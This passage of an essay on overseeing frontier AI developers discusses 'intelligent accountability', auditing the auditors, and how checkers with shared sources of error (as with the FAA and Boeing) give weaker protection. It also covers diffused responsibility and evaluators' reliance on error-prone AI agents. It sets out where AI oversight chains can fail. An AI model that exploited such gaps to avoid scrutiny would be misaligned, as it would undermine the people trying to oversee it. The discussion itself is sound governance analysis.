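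O'Neill also thought that constant inspection could damage trust by treating everybody as a suspect. That damage is easier to accept at a frontier AI developer than in a village school, because the developer could do much more harm. Her warning about indicators is harder to address, since nobody yet knows how to measure whether a very capable model is under control.

Onora O'Neill favoured "intelligent accountability", in which institutions keep some room to govern themselves and account for their work to people with the time and experience to judge it. A small group of researchers who read internal documents, talk to staff and write their own conclusions comes closer to this than a checklist does. But their work is harder to standardise, so a company could dismiss an unfavourable report as one group's opinion. Regulators probably need some fixed rules, such as deadlines for reporting incidents,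 and should leave evaluators free to investigate anything the rules miss.

### Who checks the checkers?

A person who doesn't trust Anthropic has to trust METR instead, or find somebody to check METR. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI audits, asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Brundage and colleagues propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body the US set up after the Enron scandal to supervise accountants. But somebody would have to appoint its members, and the government might choose people who wanted the industry to grow quickly or who wanted to punish a company the president disliked.

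The chain of checks can work without ever reaching a person whom everybody can trust completely, if the people in it have different reasons to tell the truth. Suppose a company, an auditor and a regulator each have a 20% chance of missing or hiding a particular danger (the figures are invented). If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%.

The parties' interests matter as much as their number. A developer wants to sell its model, a regulator wants to avoid blame for a disaster, and a non-profit evaluator wants a reputation for finding problems. A journalist or a rival would gladly expose any of them. People with such different aims would find it hard to agree on a lie, and each has a reason to report the others' mistakes.

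Checkers give much less protection when they share a source of error. Suppose the company in the example has a 10% chance of a mistake in its records that would fool every checker. The chance that all three fail then rises from 0.8% to nearly 11%, and hiring a fourth checker to read the same records would hardly help. The FAA knew largely what Boeing told it, so the FAA and Boeing's authorised engineers gave less protection than two independent checks would have. Evaluators therefore need to collect some evidence of their own, for example by running experiments on a model or talking to staff in private.

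Spreading trust can also leave nobody responsible. A company may release a model because evaluators have examined it, while the evaluators assume that the company will heed their warnings and the regulator assumes that the evaluators would have reported any problem. Somebody has to be responsible for deciding whether the release goes ahead, and needs the power and time to stop it. The embedded evaluators of 2026 don't have that power, so the usefulness of their access depends on how boards, courts and governments respond to their reports.

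Evaluators may also overlook the same problems as the companies. Mother Jones reports that the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. If a company, its auditors and its regulator all used similar models to read the records, they could all miss the same thing.
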